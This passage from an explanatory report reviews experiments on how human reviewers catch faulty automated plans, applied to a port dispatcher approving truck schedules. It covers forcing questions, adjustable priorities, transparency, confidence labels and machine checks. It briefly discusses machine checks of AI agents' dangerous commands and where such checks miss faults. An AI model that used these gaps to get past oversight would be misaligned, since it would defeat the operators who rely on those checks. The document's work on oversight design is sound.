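The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the suggestions were wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that asking for the person's own answer works better than making them wait.

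Forcing helped when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so it probably did some harm when the AI was right. A rough estimate from the figures is that, with correct suggestions, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. The difference could be chance. But only 1 schedule in 80 at the port is bad, so the same effects there would mean about 21 extra mistakes on good schedules for each additional bad one caught.

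Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also work only for people who trust their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which analysed 27 people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, even after accounting for whether the AI was right. Confidence may therefore make people resist good advice as well as bad.

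#### Questions about a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to whole plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In five writing tasks, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans had a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

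People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than people who only clicked "Proceed". The paper nevertheless concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. In that analysis, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. But it also reverses the order of all four groups, and it shows faulty plans as easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. Perhaps right and wrong judgements were coded the wrong way round in the second analysis. If so, the assumptions question did help. Until somebody settles this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

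The questions did not significantly increase workload. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it had the worst raw results. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, and they found the forcing designs more complex. A port that chose its approval screen by asking dispatchers which they liked could therefore choose the wrong one.

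Before each schedule appears, the port could ask the dispatcher to mark the lanes she believes are closed and the crane that most needs trucks, instead of asking her for a full schedule. At 10 seconds each time, this would take 40 minutes of her shift and raise her busy time from 47% to about 55%. The screen could then flag any route that conflicted with her answers. But she might start repeating her last answer without thinking, and she can't mark a closure she hasn't heard about.

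### Changing what the planner aims for

If a dispatcher keeps rejecting schedules because they favour the wrong crane, letting her set the planner's priorities would fix the fault in later schedules before they reach her.

The experiment in Clare's 2010 thesis tested adjustable priorities with 30 people, who each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles. Ten people had a planner with fixed priorities, ten could select any combination of five goals, and ten could select only one goal at a time. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes.

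The clearest benefit of adjustable priorities was that the planner proposed fewer forbidden actions. For the first ten minutes of the mission with changing orders, people were not allowed to destroy any targets. All ten people with fixed priorities had to cancel at least one strike, because they couldn't stop the planner from proposing strikes. The 20 people with adjustable priorities cancelled only one strike between them.

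Some measures of awareness also improved. In the same mission, people received messages about whether unidentified targets were hostile. Those who could combine goals updated 90% of these targets correctly, compared with 47% for those with fixed priorities. But Clare ran about 36 statistical tests, and the awareness gains are no longer significant after correcting for that many. Neither overall mission performance nor time spent on the planning screen differed significantly.

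Limiting people to one goal had disadvantages. They changed the priorities about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Three of the ten also destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, which nobody did with the other versions. If the version made no difference, all three violations would fall in this group only about 3% of the time.

At the port, adjustable priorities would help when the planner keeps crane 3 busy although the ship at crane 1 has to sail first. They wouldn't help with lane 7, because the planner is missing a fact that changing its priorities can't supply. The dispatcher may also forget to change the setting back after the ship has sailed. The planner would then produce schedules for the goal she chose, and she might have little reason to question them.

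### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Transparency means showing people what an automated system is doing and why. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 200 missions each. In each mission, a program recommended one of two vehicles, and the student either accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The program was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the calculation included and how they had changed each vehicle's scores.

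With the extra detail, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations instead of about 86%, and decided about a second faster. The detail barely changed how often they rejected wrong recommendations (73%, compared with 72% without it), even though it included evidence of the errors. If the program had overlooked rain, for example, the map showed a rain symbol that was missing from the program's chart, so students could have found the error by comparing the two.

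If the port's dispatcher had the same rates, she would wrongly reject about 21 good schedules a shift instead of 33, but would catch almost the same number of bad ones. Showing her the planner's reasons would therefore reduce truck delays without making the approval much safer.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this type of task and found the same pattern. More detail made people faster and more accurate overall, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the advice and did not help them reject wrong advice. When they could choose whether to open the detail, they opened it on only 41% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

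#### When explanations mislead

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice, as *AI Watchdog* notes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people first chose an answer and then saw an AI's suggestion. When a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. When the explanation was a bar chart, however, people with experience switched to the wrong suggestion 59% of the time. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled both tutors and members of the public, whether the suggestions came as plain labels, with written reasons or with highlighted text.

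Explanations seem more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. If the planner shows that nobody has confirmed since 06:00 that lane 7 is open, the dispatcher knows which camera to look at, whereas a message that the lane saves 40 seconds doesn't make the 10:02 schedule any easier to check. The planner can show how old its data are even when it can't detect that they are wrong.

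#### Statements of confidence

About half the students in the 2024 experiment were also told whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Students rejected 64% of wrong recommendations when the program was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident. The labels changed which recommendations they accepted, but had no overall benefit. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from confidence estimates in a task about avoiding ship collisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback intended to correct people's trust in the automation did not improve their accuracy either.

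A confidence label would be worse than useless for lane 7. The planner would give the 10:02 schedule a high confidence rating, because its data contain no sign of a problem.

#### What the reviews add

Reviews differ on how much transparency helps. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 experiments, about half of them military. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found large gains in accuracy, but also greater dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves performance on average.

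A port should check how these reviews measured performance, because people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a machine that is usually right.

### Showing what changed

Suppose that, on average, three of the 12 routes change from one schedule to the next. If the screen highlighted what had changed since the last accepted schedule, the dispatcher could concentrate on 720 changed routes a shift instead of reading all 2,880. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite Christoffersen and Woods's argument that feedback about changes helps people detect abnormalities quickly and anticipate what comes next.

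Highlighting should help most with changes that nobody requested, such as the altitude limits that a flight computer deleted without many pilots noticing. At the port, the dispatcher would see that a schedule meant to clear the queue at crane 3 also took a truck away from crane 1.

But a route can become bad without changing. If trucks 4 and 9 were already due to use lane 7 before it closed, the 10:02 schedule would repeat their routes and the screen would highlight nothing. The display therefore needs to mark changes in the yard as well, such as a new entry in the repair crews' log. It should also compare each schedule with one from an hour earlier, because a container that slips by 2 minutes at a time will otherwise never stand out.

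### Leaving some checks to a machine

A program can check whether a container is still in the yard, whether the rules allow chemicals in a certain stack and whether a route uses a lane that the repair log lists as closed. The port should run these checks before the dispatcher sees the schedule. The checks need data from outside the planner, or they will miss the closure too. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that a machine can be much better than a person at checking.

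The dispatcher may check less carefully once a program has approved a schedule. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. But suppose the program stops two of the three bad schedules in a shift. Even if the dispatcher always missed the third, one bad schedule would get through, compared with 1.2 now. The port would be worse off only if the third schedule was much more harmful than the other two, or if the program blocked too many good schedules. To discourage her from relying on the program too much, the screen should list what it did not check, such as whether the schedule serves the most urgent ship.

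### Which remedy for which failure

For the port, a check against the repair log should come first, because it addresses the lane 7 fault directly and takes the dispatcher almost no time. The check depends on the crew recording the closure promptly, so she still needs the radio and cameras.

Slow takeover is the hardest failure to fix by redesigning the approval. In some of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people responded faster to upsets and hazards when the automation was more transparent. A clear display of every truck's position, load and destination might help the dispatcher catch up after the planner fails, but she would still need practice at routing by hand.

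| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person plans and the machine criticises | Missed wrong implementation; perhaps slow takeover, through practice | Good that it beats no help, in one medical task; untested there against approval | About 5 minutes per schedule |
| The person answers first | Missed wrong goal or implementation | Mixed: helped in one large experiment, while other forcing designs failed in a later one | About 10 seconds per schedule for a short answer; may feel cumbersome |
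| Questions about assumptions | Missed wrong goal or implementation | Weak: two analyses of the same experiment conflict | A short question for each plan |
| Adjustable priorities | Missed wrong goal | Moderate for preventing forbidden proposals; no significant gain in overall performance | Time spent changing settings, and the risk of a wrong one |
| Reasons behind the plan | Overload, by speeding up decisions | Fairly good for speed and for accepting good plans; no gain in catching bad ones | More inclination to agree |
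| Confidence labels | None clearly | Two experiments found no overall benefit | False reassurance when the machine is confidently wrong |
| Highlighted changes | Missed wrong implementation; overload | Indirect: pilots miss changes they did not request | Less attention to routes that stay the same |
| Machine checks with separate data | Missed wrong implementation; overload | Strong in one company's test of AI agents; depends on the fault and the data | False alarms, and less care with what remains |
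| Planted bad plans | Missed wrong goal or implementation | Useful for measuring misses; uncertain as a cure | More wrong rejections |
| Returns to manual planning | Slow takeover | Plausible; long-term effect on skill untested | About an hour per shift |
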